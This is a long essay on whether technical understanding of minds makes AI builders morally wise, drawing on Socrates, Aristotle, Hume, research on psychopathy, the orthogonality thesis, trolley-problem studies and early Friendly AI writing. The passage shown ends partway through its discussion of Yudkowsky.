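# Does understanding minds and building AI make people morally wise?

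## The question and what would count as an answer

Philosophers since Socrates have argued over whether knowledge brings virtue. The development of artificial intelligence has made one version of that question practical, namely whether understanding minds makes people morally wise. A fairly small number of people now build systems that reason, converse and act on instructions. Some observers expect that anyone who understands minds well enough to do this will also have good moral standards. Others hold that a person can know how a mind works and still judge or act badly, because engineers, like everybody else, are prone to vanity, ambition and self-deception. AI theorists have also argued since the 2000s over what sort of person could build an advanced AI at all.

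The dispute is about the builders' judgement. Whether their machines behave morally is a separate question, since luck or mistakes might make a system behave better or worse than its builders' judgement would suggest.

### Why the builders' judgement matters

People who train an AI model cannot avoid determining what it will aim at. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. They write that once Anthropic had decided to create Claude, "even inaction is a kind of action". A developer who gives no thought to how a model should treat a lonely user still shapes how it will treat one, by leaving that to the training data and the pressure to sell the product. Askell and colleagues concede that Anthropic's commercial incentive might affect the traits the company brings out in Claude.

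Many of these choices look minor. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains how the maker of ChatGPT writes rules for its models' behaviour, includes the case of a user who wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and it counts a reply that opens with ethical questions about tobacco as a violation. Sensible people could prefer either reply, but OpenAI had to pick one, and its models are then meant to give that kind of reply to everyone who asks. The top-level goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also include protecting the company from legal and reputational harm, alongside empowering users and preventing serious harm to people.

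The builders also decide who may direct the system. OpenAI uses a "chain of command", in which the company's firmest rules override instructions from developers (the businesses that build products on the model) and users. Anthropic likewise gives most trust to itself, then to businesses, then to users, although it does not treat the order as strict. Askell and colleagues warn that an AI that always submitted to its developers would behave well only as long as the developers' own aims were good, so they want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. They reason that people who seized power in the past needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom could refuse, whereas advanced AI might do the same work without them. But Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse, so this safeguard depends partly on the judgement it is meant to check.

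In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, places AI companies directly after authoritarian governments as a source of risk. He notes that the companies control large datacentres and know better than anyone how to use the most capable models, and that some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people.

AI builders can try to keep their own values out of the systems they build. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, rather than on its programmers' opinions. OpenAI, more modestly, asks its models to follow legitimate instructions instead of pursuing the good of humanity on their own account, because otherwise the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Both approaches leave the builders less to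 decide, but somebody still has to choose the procedure, decide whose wishes count, and resist changing the procedure when it gives an unwelcome answer.

### Four things that the word "wise" runs together

A woman with a doctorate in psychology has an eighty-four-year-old father who has begun to drive badly. She knows how attention and reaction time decline with age, why people overrate their own driving, and which words will put him on the defensive. This is technical understanding of mind, meaning knowledge of how thinking, feeling and deciding work. It can come from cognitive science, psychology or AI engineering. She has this understanding in every version of the story below.

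Suppose she believes that a parent who has become a burden no longer has a right to decide anything. She uses the trouble with the car to frighten him into signing over his house, and she feels no guilt afterwards. The scheme works because she understands his mind. But she lacks moral knowledge, which is being right about what is good, bad, permitted or required.

Suppose instead that she knows she ought to tell him the truth and then drive him to the shops herself. Driving him would take up every Saturday. She puts the conversation off until the spring, then puts it off again. She has the moral knowledge but lacks moral motivation, the readiness to act on one's moral judgements even when that requires personal sacrifice.

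Or suppose that she knows what matters and is ready to give up her Saturdays, but handles the conversation badly. She raises the subject at his birthday lunch, in front of the grandchildren, with a printout of accident statistics. She humiliates him, and he drives home angry. She lacks practical wisdom, the skill of judging what to do in a particular, uncertain situation where values conflict (here his safety, other people's safety and his dignity).

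The four overlap slightly. Practical wisdom needs some understanding of people, so knowing psychology might well improve it. This is probably the most promising way that understanding minds could make someone wiser, though it offers much less help to the daughter who wants the house.

AI companies make similar distinctions when they write about their models. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic attribute most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. By good values they mean ethical motivation together with the practical wisdom to apply it, and a contributor to Lawfare identified this practical wisdom as Aristotle's *phronesis*. OpenAI writes that, in ethics, "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make." The companies were not writing about their own staff, and people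 may differ from models here, since a child usually learns to reason and to care about others at the same time. Still, neither company expects moral judgement to come automatically with intelligence.

Moral knowledge is the hardest of the four to measure, because people disagree about what is right. Matt Scherer discusses an essay by the writer Adam Elkus on this problem in a post republished by the Future of Life Institute as *Too smart for our own good?*. Elkus argues that AI researchers who speak of trade-offs and value functions have already assumed a utilitarian ethics, which judges acts by the total good they produce. Scherer adds that billions of religious people and many individualists would reject that assumption, and that few of them attend the conferences where researchers discuss AI safety. A study that scored people by their agreement with one moral theory would therefore mostly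 measure who shares the theory. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by studying conduct that nearly everyone condemns, such as cheating or lying for gain, or by checking whether people live up to the standards they profess.

### Three claims of different strength

People who expect the builders of AI to have good judgement may be making any of three claims, and evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

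One claim is that understanding minds causes moral wisdom. If this is true, teaching people how minds work should make them judge or act better than they otherwise would have. A well-run study would count against it if people who learned a good deal about the mind then behaved no better than comparable people who did not. The claim can also hold for one component of moral wisdom and fail for another. For example, a course on human bias might sharpen someone's practical judgement without changing their willingness to make sacrifices.

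A weaker claim is that understanding minds and moral wisdom tend to occur together, whatever the cause. Perhaps patient, curious people become good at both. This would be enough for someone who only wants to know whether to trust the people building AI. A comparison would count against the claim if people with a deep understanding of minds turned out morally no better, or worse, than others of similar age, education and income. But a tendency across the whole population may not help much in judging the people who run AI companies. They all know a great deal, so differences in knowledge can hardly explain differences in their conduct, and ambition and luck also helped them reach their positions.

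The remaining claim, the selection argument, is that building advanced AI is so demanding that only people of sound judgement could succeed at it. The argument doesn't require that knowledge improves anyone, because the difficulty of the task keeps out people with unsound judgement. Since the claim allows no exceptions, one clear case of a person or team with bad moral judgement building an advanced AI would refute it.

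Much depends on what it means to "succeed" at building AI. Yudkowsky divided building a reliably beneficial AI into three problems: keeping the system's goal stable while it modifies itself, choosing something nice for it to do, and specifying the goal so that pursuing it does not wipe out humanity. He thought the last was the hardest. In his example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He contrasted this work with the easier job of building a system that destroys everyone, which someone could do by trying things until something works, without necessarily understanding why. He also observed that most successful revolutions then fail at "being nice".

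The selection argument is nearly true by definition if success means that everything ends well, and it then gives no assurance about who will get a powerful system running first. If success means only getting such a system to run, the argument makes a prediction that could turn out to be false. Its defenders also need to say beforehand which systems count as advanced. Otherwise they can dismiss any bad builder as a counterexample by saying that the builder's system wasn't advanced enough.

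Yudkowsky's remark about trying things until something works also bears on the other two claims. Both have consequences for AI companies only if the people there understand minds, and someone can be skilled at training a model without much insight into how it thinks, let alone how people do. OpenAI describes getting its models to behave as intended as "both an art and an active area of research". If an engineer with little understanding of minds behaves badly, that isn't evidence against the idea that understanding minds improves people.

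### Reading the evidence

Suppose a survey found that psychologists are kinder than accountants. Studying psychology might have made them kinder, kind people might be more likely to choose psychology, or something else, such as their upbringing, might have led to both. This correlation alone doesn't establish which explanation is right. Researchers can test whether the training makes people kinder by randomly assigning who receives it. With enough participants, the two groups should start out about equally kind, so a later difference in behaviour probably comes from the training.

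Researchers call it self-selection when people sort themselves into an occupation in this way. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, describes an example from early research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human. He thought the field attracted people who failed to see how hard the problem was, while the most able researchers knew their limits and made careers in mainstream AI. Measuring the judgement of AGI researchers in 2008 would have shown who was drawn to the subject, but little about how working on it affects people. Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that later researchers would be similar, because a breakthrough could fill the field with different kinds of people. He relied on personal impressions from conferences, and several readers doubted that he could judge people who thought differently from him.

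A finding also needs replication, in which other researchers repeat the study with new participants to see whether they get the same result. By convention, psychologists usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. So if twenty teams test an effect that does not exist, on average one of them will "find" it, and that team is the most likely to be published. Studies also often miss real effects. A study of forty people can easily miss a modest improvement, so failing to find an effect is evidence against it only when the study was large enough to detect it.

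Single cases need the most care because they are the most vivid. In the comments on *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky asked whether someone could reliably build a mind from scratch, alone, and still be a creationist. Some readers replied with the names of brilliant people who held strange beliefs. One was Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel prize for a method of copying DNA and was also an AIDS denier. His case refutes the claim that great scientific ability always brings sound judgement outside one's own field, but it doesn't show how often great scientists lack that judgement. Only a creationist who had built an AGI would refute Yudkowsky's narrower claim that nobody today could be a creationist and also know enough about thinking to build one.

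One leader with poor moral judgement is weak evidence about what AI leaders are usually like. Suppose the leaders of twenty AI companies were drawn at random from a pool in which 95 per cent have sound moral judgement. The chance that at least one of the twenty lacks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If only half the pool had sound judgement, the chance would be practically 100 per cent. Finding at least one bad leader is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely in the second case as in the first. To draw a firmer conclusion, we would also have to count the good leaders, who seldom make news.

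The evidence ranges from laboratory experiments to AI companies' conduct up to late 2026. Experiments come closest to isolating a cause, but they usually involve volunteers and small stakes. Comparisons of trained groups and surveys of AI researchers describe the relevant people better but don't establish causes. Historical cases and company conduct involve experts with real power and a lot to lose, but there are too few cases to show what such people usually do.

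## Philosophical arguments on whether knowledge brings virtue

### Socrates: nobody does wrong knowingly

The boldest claim for knowledge comes from Socrates, who held that people do wrong only through ignorance. In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras* (here in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1924), he complains that most people think of knowledge as a kind of slave, which passion, pleasure, pain, love or fear can drag about. They believe that a man can know what is best and still do something else because pleasure overcomes him. Socrates thinks that this explanation makes no sense. His argument runs roughly as follows:

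1. Pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil. People call some pleasures bad only because illness or poverty follows, and they call surgery good only because health follows.
2. Someone who gives in to a harmful pleasure therefore accepts a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good.
3. Nobody who believes that a better course is open to him chooses a worse one.
4. So the person who gives in must have misjudged the amounts. Near pleasures look larger than distant pains, much as near objects look larger than distant ones.
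5. Misjudging amounts is a form of ignorance, and an "art of measurement" would cure it.

Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is just ignorance, and that a person who could measure good and evil correctly would always act well. Suppose an evening's drinking brings 10 units of pleasure and the next day brings 15 units of pain. A man who drinks must have judged the pain to be less than 10 units because it was a day away. If he had judged it correctly, then by step 3 he would have stayed sober. Socrates treats courage the same way, arguing that cowards run from battle because they don't know what is worth dreading. Protagoras had said that very ignorant men can be very brave, but he eventually stops answering Socrates's questions.

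Socrates asks his listeners to name a good other than pleasure, and they can't, but many later readers could. If keeping a promise is good in a different way from a pleasant evening, the two can't be measured on one scale, and someone can be tempted by the evening while knowing that the promise matters more. Step 3 is just as doubtful, because it assumes that people always choose what they think best, which Socrates himself says most people deny.

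Even if every step of the argument is right, it gives little reason to expect the builders of AI to be virtuous. The measuring covers only a person's own pleasures and pains, and a daughter who frightens her father into signing over his house may have measured hers correctly. To call her ignorant, Socrates has to add that wronging other people harms the wrongdoer, which he argues in other dialogues. He is also talking about moral knowledge, the knowledge of good and evil. A psychologist might explain exactly why near pleasures look large without knowing which pleasures are worth having. Her explanation could help someone with the measuring, but only after they had decided what to measure.

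Plato ends the *Protagoras* by making fun of both speakers for undermining the positions they started with. Socrates first denied that virtue can be taught, but then argued that it is knowledge, which should make it teachable. Protagoras ended up arguing that virtue is almost anything other than knowledge, even though he teaches it for a living.

### Aristotle on skill and weakness of will

Aristotle, in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, separates the ability to make things from the ability to act well. A builder aims to produce a house, which people can judge without considering his character. Good action has no separate product, because acting well is itself the aim. Aristotle adds that in a craft we think better of someone who goes wrong on purpose than of someone who goes wrong by accident, but with practical wisdom we think worse of him. By this test, an engineer who deliberately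 trains a chatbot to flatter its users is more skilled than one who does it by mistake, but not wiser.

Practical wisdom also takes time. Aristotle says that young people become excellent mathematicians, but nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because it requires familiarity with particular cases, which comes only from experience. In his example, someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. If this is right, a brilliant researcher of twenty-five may lack practical wisdom because she hasn't had enough experience.

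Aristotle uses "cleverness" to mean the ability to reach whatever goal one has set. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, but cleverness serves a bad goal equally well, and then he calls it "mere smartness". He also argues that nobody can be practically wise without being good, because wickedness deceives people about which goals are worth having. This is partly a decision about how to use the word "wise", and bad people can still be clever. But it means that defenders of the selection argument have to show that building advanced AI requires practical wisdom as well as craft and cleverness.

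In Book VI, Aristotle argues that Socrates was wrong to think the virtues are forms of knowledge, but right that nobody fully has them without practical wisdom.

Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* deals with people who act against their better judgement. The translation calls them incontinent, and modern philosophers usually call them weak-willed. Aristotle says that Socrates' view plainly contradicts the observed facts. Before temptation arrives, the weak-willed man doesn't think he ought to give in, and he is likely to be sorry afterwards. Aristotle compares him to a city that has good laws but never uses them, and a wicked man to a city that uses its laws but has wicked ones.

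Aristotle explains how this can happen by distinguishing several ways of knowing something. A man can have knowledge without using it, as a sleeping geometer does. He can also know a general rule and fail to apply it to the thing in front of him. For example, he may accept a rule against eating sweets but also believe that sweet things are pleasant. When he sees something sweet, his appetite makes him act on the second belief and reach for it. Anger or strong desire can put him in the condition of a drunk reciting the verses of the philosopher Empedocles. Saying the right words does not prove that he knows what he is saying, since beginners at a science can also string its phrases together before they know it.

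Aristotle says that Socrates' view contradicts the facts, but he then concedes much of it. He argues that passion overcomes only the perception of the particular case, so the position that Socrates wanted "actually seems to result". Passion never overcomes full knowledge, because full knowledge is absent when the conflict occurs. This is hard to square with people who seem to do wrong knowingly, like a sales manager who writes in her diary that the figures mislead customers and sends them out the next morning. On Aristotle's account, she must have stopped properly seeing what she was doing. Perhaps she had, but the account comes close to guaranteeing that answer, because any failure to act on knowledge counts as a sign that the knowledge wasn't active.

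Whether passion overrides knowledge or temporarily suspends it hardly matters for judging people in positions of trust, because in either case someone can know what is right one day and act against it the next. Aristotle holds that a clever person can be weak-willed. He also extends weakness of will from food, drink and sex to anger, honour and gain, although he considers these cases weakness only by analogy and less shameful. Honour and gain are likely temptations in a fast-growing company.

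### Hume on facts, values and motives

A weak-willed person still wants to do right. David Hume doubted that knowledge alone could produce this desire, and he also doubted that anyone could work out what is right from knowledge of facts.

In a paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarks that writers on morality first argue about what is the case and then, without explanation, begin to say what ought to be. He finds it "altogether inconceivable" how an "ought" could follow from an "is". Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, counts the paragraph among the most discussed in the *Treatise*.

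Suppose a company's researchers establish that flattery keeps lonely users talking for longer, and that these users feel worse after a month. To conclude that the company ought to stop, we need a further premise, such as that one ought not to make people miserable for profit. Nearly everyone accepts this premise, which makes it easy to overlook, but no study of users could establish it. The facts still matter a great deal, because a manager who accepts the premise learns from them that she has a reason to change the product.

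Some philosophers think that moral conclusions can be derived from facts alone. In *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, John Searle (1964) began with the fact that Jones has said he promises to pay Smith five dollars, and argued in a few steps that Jones ought to pay. Critics replied that the argument assumes, without stating it, that people ought to keep their promises. Even if Searle was right, his method works for promises and similar institutions, and gives little reason to think that moral conclusions follow from the psychology of attention or memory.

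In the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume argues that morality moves people to act and reason alone cannot, so moral rules are not conclusions of reason. According to what philosophers now call the Humean theory of motivation, a belief moves someone to act only together with a desire. A doctor who believes that a medicine cures malaria fetches it because she also wants the patient to live. A murderer with the same belief would hide the medicine because he wants the patient to die. Hume also observes, at the start of the section, that conclusions we reach by hard reasoning in the study seem to vanish when we return to ordinary life.

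Three claims about moral motivation all look plausible but cannot all be true: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements motivate by themselves, and beliefs motivate only with the help of a desire. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that externalists reject the second claim and say that moral judgements move only people who have some relevant desire. Others, including Huemer in *Moral Motivation*, reject the third claim, which is Hume's theory of motivation. Huemer argues that reason sometimes produces moral judgements that can move us whatever we wanted before.

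Motivational internalism, the rival to externalism, is the view that, necessarily, if I sincerely judge that I morally ought to do something, I will be motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). Ordinary experience gives it some support. If a man says he ought to visit his sick brother, and then shows no inclination to go and no discomfort at staying away, we start to doubt that he meant it. But internalism doesn't guarantee that people will act on their moral judgments, because the motivation can be weak and can lose to a stronger one. If internalism is true, an engineer who judges that she ought to report a fault will feel some motivation to report it, but she may still keep quiet to protect her bonus.

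Externalists reply with the example of an "amoralist", whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them. Internalists can answer that an amoralist only repeats what other people call wrong. But they could then dismiss anyone who isn't moved as insincere, so that no case could count against their view.

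Brain research has not settled the dispute. It suggests that normal action requires a desire, but *Moral judgment and motivation* (May, 2012) points out that Hume's opponents often accept this. They think a moral belief can produce the desire, so researchers would need to find out whether the desire always has to come first.

### What psychopaths know

Externalists often cite psychopaths as real examples of amoralists. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose typical signs are callousness, manipulation and impulsive, often criminal behaviour. If psychopaths do wrong because they can't tell right from wrong, this gives some support to Socrates's view. If they can tell and don't care, moral knowledge is not enough for moral motivation.

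Much of the research uses a task that psychologists devised for children, described in *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014). The researcher asks whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher permits it, but that hitting is not. The psychologist James Blair gave the task to a small sample of psychopaths, who tended to say that no offence would be acceptable, even with permission. One explanation is that people without empathy can't see what makes hurting someone different from breaking a rule. Levy calls this account of psychopaths popular but highly controversial. Another is that prisoners condemn every offence because they want to look reformed.

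Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed their version to reduce this problem. They asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group of healthy people outside prison, to choose which acts were moral wrongs and which merely broke a convention. An offender could therefore no longer make a good impression by condemning everything equally. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well offenders did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score helped to explain their performance.

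Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there is too little data to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. This is a weaker claim than that psychopaths can know it. A study of 109 people could miss a small effect, and some components of psychopathy did matter, so some psychopathic traits may affect moral understanding.

Other studies disagree with one another. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopaths, other offenders and healthy people, and found the same pattern of judgements in all three groups. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) write that such results have puzzled researchers because they suggest that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge but behave immorally. In their own experiment, however, psychopathic offenders were more willing than other offenders to excuse someone who had harmed a person by accident. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes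 a study that asked some American online workers whether they found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their understanding of what society condemns and in their personal standards.

The difference between these two questions matters for the philosophers' dispute because a prisoner who sorts the acts correctly has shown that he knows which ones other people regard as morally wrong, but he may not judge them wrong himself. Internalists claim only that people's own sincere judgements move them, so psychopathy doesn't refute internalism. It does cast doubt on whether knowing other people's moral standards is enough to make someone care about them, and a person who understands minds well might have only that knowledge.

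### The orthogonality thesis

AI theorists have asked a similar question about minds of any kind, including artificial ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is close to Aristotle's cleverness. He sees nothing paradoxical in an extremely intelligent machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach.

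As a young man, Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to find morality by itself, but he later became one of the thesis's best-known defenders. The version he put to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016 included the statement "moral internalism is false". Bostrom's version doesn't need that statement, because a machine that never makes a sincere moral judgement could pursue its goal of counting sand even if internalism is true.

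A moral realist, who holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, may object to the thesis. A mind able to discover everything else would presumably discover these truths too and, if fully rational, would act on them. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over much milder pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about pain, time or himself, but his preference still looks irrational. If preferences can be irrational, perhaps a sufficiently rational mind would abandon a goal such as counting grains of sand.

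Bostrom discusses the same man and replies that the man could still be excellent at planning. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense doesn't include having sensible goals, so the realist's objection depends on a richer idea of reason. The realist also has to explain how a mind that starts with strange values would arrive at the true ones, since careful thought can remove contradictions but consistent values can still be terrible.

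This argument tells us little about human engineers, whichever side is right. A man two metres tall could in principle have tiny feet, but height and shoe size are closely correlated. Likewise, intelligence and goodness might go together in human beings, who share an evolutionary history, mostly grow up in families and depend on one another's cooperation, even if some possible minds have one without the other. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) wrote in *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* that someone who fully accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. That may follow from a claim about the minds we actually meet, but not from Bostrom's claim, which is only about which combinations are possible.

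Even if the moral realist is right that a perfectly rational mind would be good, that wouldn't show that the engineers who build AI are good. A researcher can be rational enough to train a powerful model but not enough to notice when ambition distorts her judgment. When Yudkowsky wrote that AIs are not automatically nice, Caplan agreed, but asked what creature or group is, and said that humanity certainly isn't.

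### What the footbridge case can teach

Most of the arguments so far count against a link between understanding minds and being good. The best argument for a link is more modest than Socrates' claim. People often trust their moral intuitions without knowing what produces them, and cognitive science may show that some of these intuitions come from an unreliable source. Someone who learns this can correct those intuitions, and so gain moral knowledge from a technical understanding of the mind. Peter Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) and the psychologist Joshua Greene's *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) defend versions of this idea.

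Both rely on a pair of imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, you can pull a switch that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people say that you may. In the second, you are standing on a footbridge beside a large stranger, and you can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Most people say that you may not, even though acting would kill one person and save five in both cases.

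In 2001 Greene and several colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas of this sort. Dilemmas that involved harming someone up close, like the footbridge case, produced more activity in regions associated with emotion. Greene and another group of colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, then looked for the feature that sets off the reaction by varying the story:

| How the stranger gets onto the track | Share who approved |
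|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch on the footbridge | 59% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch some distance away | 63% |

People's reactions depended mainly on whether the killer used his own muscular force, while distance and touch made little difference. Singer suggests an evolutionary explanation for such reactions. For most of human history people could kill one another only at close quarters, so we may have evolved a strong aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing by flipping a switch.

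People object more to killing one person to save five when the killing takes muscular force. According to the argument, that force makes no moral difference, so the extra objection is a response to something irrelevant and we should give it no weight.

Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, attacked this kind of argument at the step where it calls a factor morally irrelevant. We make that judgement by thinking about the cases and finding that the factor doesn't seem to matter, which relies on a moral intuition that no scan or survey can replace. After that, Berker argues, the neuroscience adds little, since we could have compared the cases without knowing which parts of the brain were active. He also points out that evolution shaped our concern for saving the greater number too, and that this concern may overlook things that matter.

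An opponent of pushing might say that the important difference is whether the plan requires someone's body, not whether it involves force. Pushing the man off the footbridge does, whereas the death in the switch case is a side effect, because that plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. But in experiments, almost twice as many people approve of the trapdoor plan as of pushing, though it also requires the man's body. Someone who believed that she objected only to using people may discover from this that she was also reacting to muscular force, which she could hardly have learned by introspection.

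But she still has to decide what to do about it. If force doesn't matter, she should judge the push and the trapdoor alike. She could do that by accepting the push, as Singer would like, or by rejecting the trapdoor, and the percentages give her no reason to prefer either.

Greene accepts that science yields no moral conclusions without a moral premise, but he replies that the premise can be so uncontroversial that the conclusion depends mostly on the science. Suppose research shows that jurors punish black defendants more severely than white ones for the same crime. Almost everyone already agrees that race shouldn't matter, so they will conclude that the verdicts are unjust. Psychology probably improves moral judgement mainly in this way. The footbridge case is harder because people disagree about the moral premise too.

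He also argues that gut reactions are like a camera's automatic settings, which work well in familiar conditions. Evolution, culture and personal experience haven't prepared them for new kinds of problem, so for those we should switch to manual and reason things out. This seems sensible advice for people building AI. But reasoning has to start from some view of what matters, such as that every life counts equally, and people can't get that view from reasoning alone.

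Willingness to push may also not be a sign of wisdom. Bartels and Pizarro (2011) gave people dilemmas and personality questionnaires. Those who more strongly endorsed the utilitarian answer, which sacrifices one person to save more, scored higher on psychopathy, on Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and on a feeling that life is meaningless. This doesn't make the utilitarian answer wrong, but researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether someone approves of pushing because he values all six lives equally or because killing doesn't trouble him much.

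So understanding minds can lead people with decent moral premises to better conclusions if they are willing to examine their own intuitions as well as other people's. It helps someone with bad premises much less, like the daughter who wanted her father's house.

### Moral experts

If learning and careful thought can improve moral views, some people should be better at moral questions than others. *Moral Experts* (Singer, 1972) defends this view against earlier philosophers such as C. D. Broad and A. J. Ayer, who had denied that moral philosophers have any special authority to tell people what to do. Singer argued that reaching a sound moral view requires gathering facts, spotting bad arguments and guarding against one's own biases. He concluded that someone with training in argument, a good grasp of moral concepts and the time to concentrate on moral questions should reach sound conclusions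 more often than most people. Singer was writing about judgement, and researchers have since tried to measure whether ethics professors also behave better.

By Singer's argument, AI engineers have only part of what they would need to count as moral experts. They know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and many decisions depend on those facts. But most of them trained in mathematics or computing, and their employers mainly pay them to build models. The argument applies at least as strongly to a philosopher who learns about AI. It might also be a reason for engineers and philosophers to work together, and Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, who both helped write Anthropic's constitution, are philosophers by training.

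Sarah McGrath (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise*, argued that moral experts are hard to recognise. Anyone can check a weather forecaster by looking out of the window the next day, without knowing any meteorology, but we have no similar independent check on a moral expert. We can compare an expert's verdicts with our own moral views, but if those were reliable we wouldn't need the expert's help. When two supposed experts disagree about whether it is wrong to eat animals, people who already agree with one of them will conclude that the other is unreliable.

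We can partly check an adviser's moral judgment by finding out whether she gets her facts right, contradicts herself, changes her mind when she meets a good objection, or keeps reaching conclusions that suit her own interests. An adviser who fails these checks doesn't deserve much trust, but even a well-informed, consistent and disinterested adviser could still have mistaken values. Testing people on easy cases, such as whether slavery was wrong, wouldn't help us identify the experts, because nearly everyone now gives the right answer.

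An AI company that claims its staff have unusually good moral judgement has the same trouble proving it. Outsiders can test the company's model on programming problems and count the correct answers, but there are no agreed answers for testing the moral judgement of the people who trained it. Colleagues who vouch for one another may share the same mistakes.

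## The argument among AI theorists about who could build it

### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

AI researchers were arguing about their own moral judgement decades before they had built anything very capable. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. Weizenbaum was appalled that some people confided in a program that didn't understand what they told it, and that some psychiatrists thought similar programs might one day treat patients.

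In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some jobs, such as those of a judge or therapist, even if they could, because such work requires an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He thought many of his colleagues missed this because they had come to see people as information-processing machines. If he was right, a technical understanding of the mind can worsen someone's moral judgement, at least when they mistake it for a complete account of people.

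John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, answered Weizenbaum's book with a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), in which he called it moralistic and incoherent. He warned that moralising invites abuse by people in authority when it is both vehement and vague. Weizenbaum had quoted him as asking what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the question, provided it meant what we could eventually tell a computer.

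Both men knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive, yet they disagreed about which jobs computers should do. They disagreed partly about what a mind is and partly about what matters in a courtroom or a consulting room, and their expertise didn't settle the second question.

### Making the programmers matter less

A quarter of a century later, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to design AI so that its programmers' morals would matter less, rather than find programmers with good morals. He had recently co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to work on what he called Friendly AI, meaning advanced AI designed to be reliably beneficial to humans. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that a truly perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. In his view, once the AI had matured,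 their moral views would count for no more than anyone else's.

Yudkowsky (2002) explained his reasons in a message to a mailing list. He argued that a self-improving AI might have permanent effects, so if the outcome depended on small flaws in the programmers, any flaw would put humanity's future at risk. He also thought that the future belongs to everyone, and that a few programmers who shaped it to their own taste would be stealing it. He proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", under which programmers should use only methods they would be comfortable seeing another team use, even one with different morals.

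In his method, roughly, the young AI first learns its programmers' answers to moral questions and then investigates what produced them. Some causes are peculiar to one person, while others, such as the pleasure of helping someone, are common to nearly all human beings. The AI tries replacing a programmer's level of altruism with a typical level, or with the highest there is. If the programmers agree that the resulting moral views are better than their own, the AI starts to rely on the shared human source instead of the programmers' original answers. By repeating this, it gradually shifts the basis of its morality from a few individuals to humanity.

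But at each early step the programmers decide whether the new views are an improvement. A team that regarded compassion as a weakness might reject the corrections it most needed. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to take over these decisions once the programmers could see that it judged better than they did, but they would have to rely on their own questionable judgement to see that.

Yudkowsky had a low opinion of unaided human judgement. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he says that people make excuses that keep them from seeing their own mistakes, and that groups are often more trustworthy than individuals because those excuses are less likely to fool an outsider. The glossary suggests a remedy called "Mirror". Trainees would philosophise inside a brain scanner, which would show them when they were using the parts of the brain responsible for hatred and rationalisation, so that they could learn to stop.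 He says nobody had tried this, but mentions it as a possible way to train Friendly AI programmers. It is an unusually literal version of the claim that understanding minds makes people morally wise.

The selection argument appears in the same work, in a passage against government regulation. Yudkowsky writes that the existing safeguard is that the most advanced projects will have the brightest researchers, who are most likely to handle the problems of Friendly AI. He trusts this process more than a review board of eminent, elderly scientists. He asks why convening a committee would solve the problem of making AI Friendly if it wouldn't solve the problem of building AI. His argument is about competence, and he doesn't say that the brightest researchers will also be good people. In the answers to common questions, he also says that some scientists work on something for years without thinking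 through its implications.

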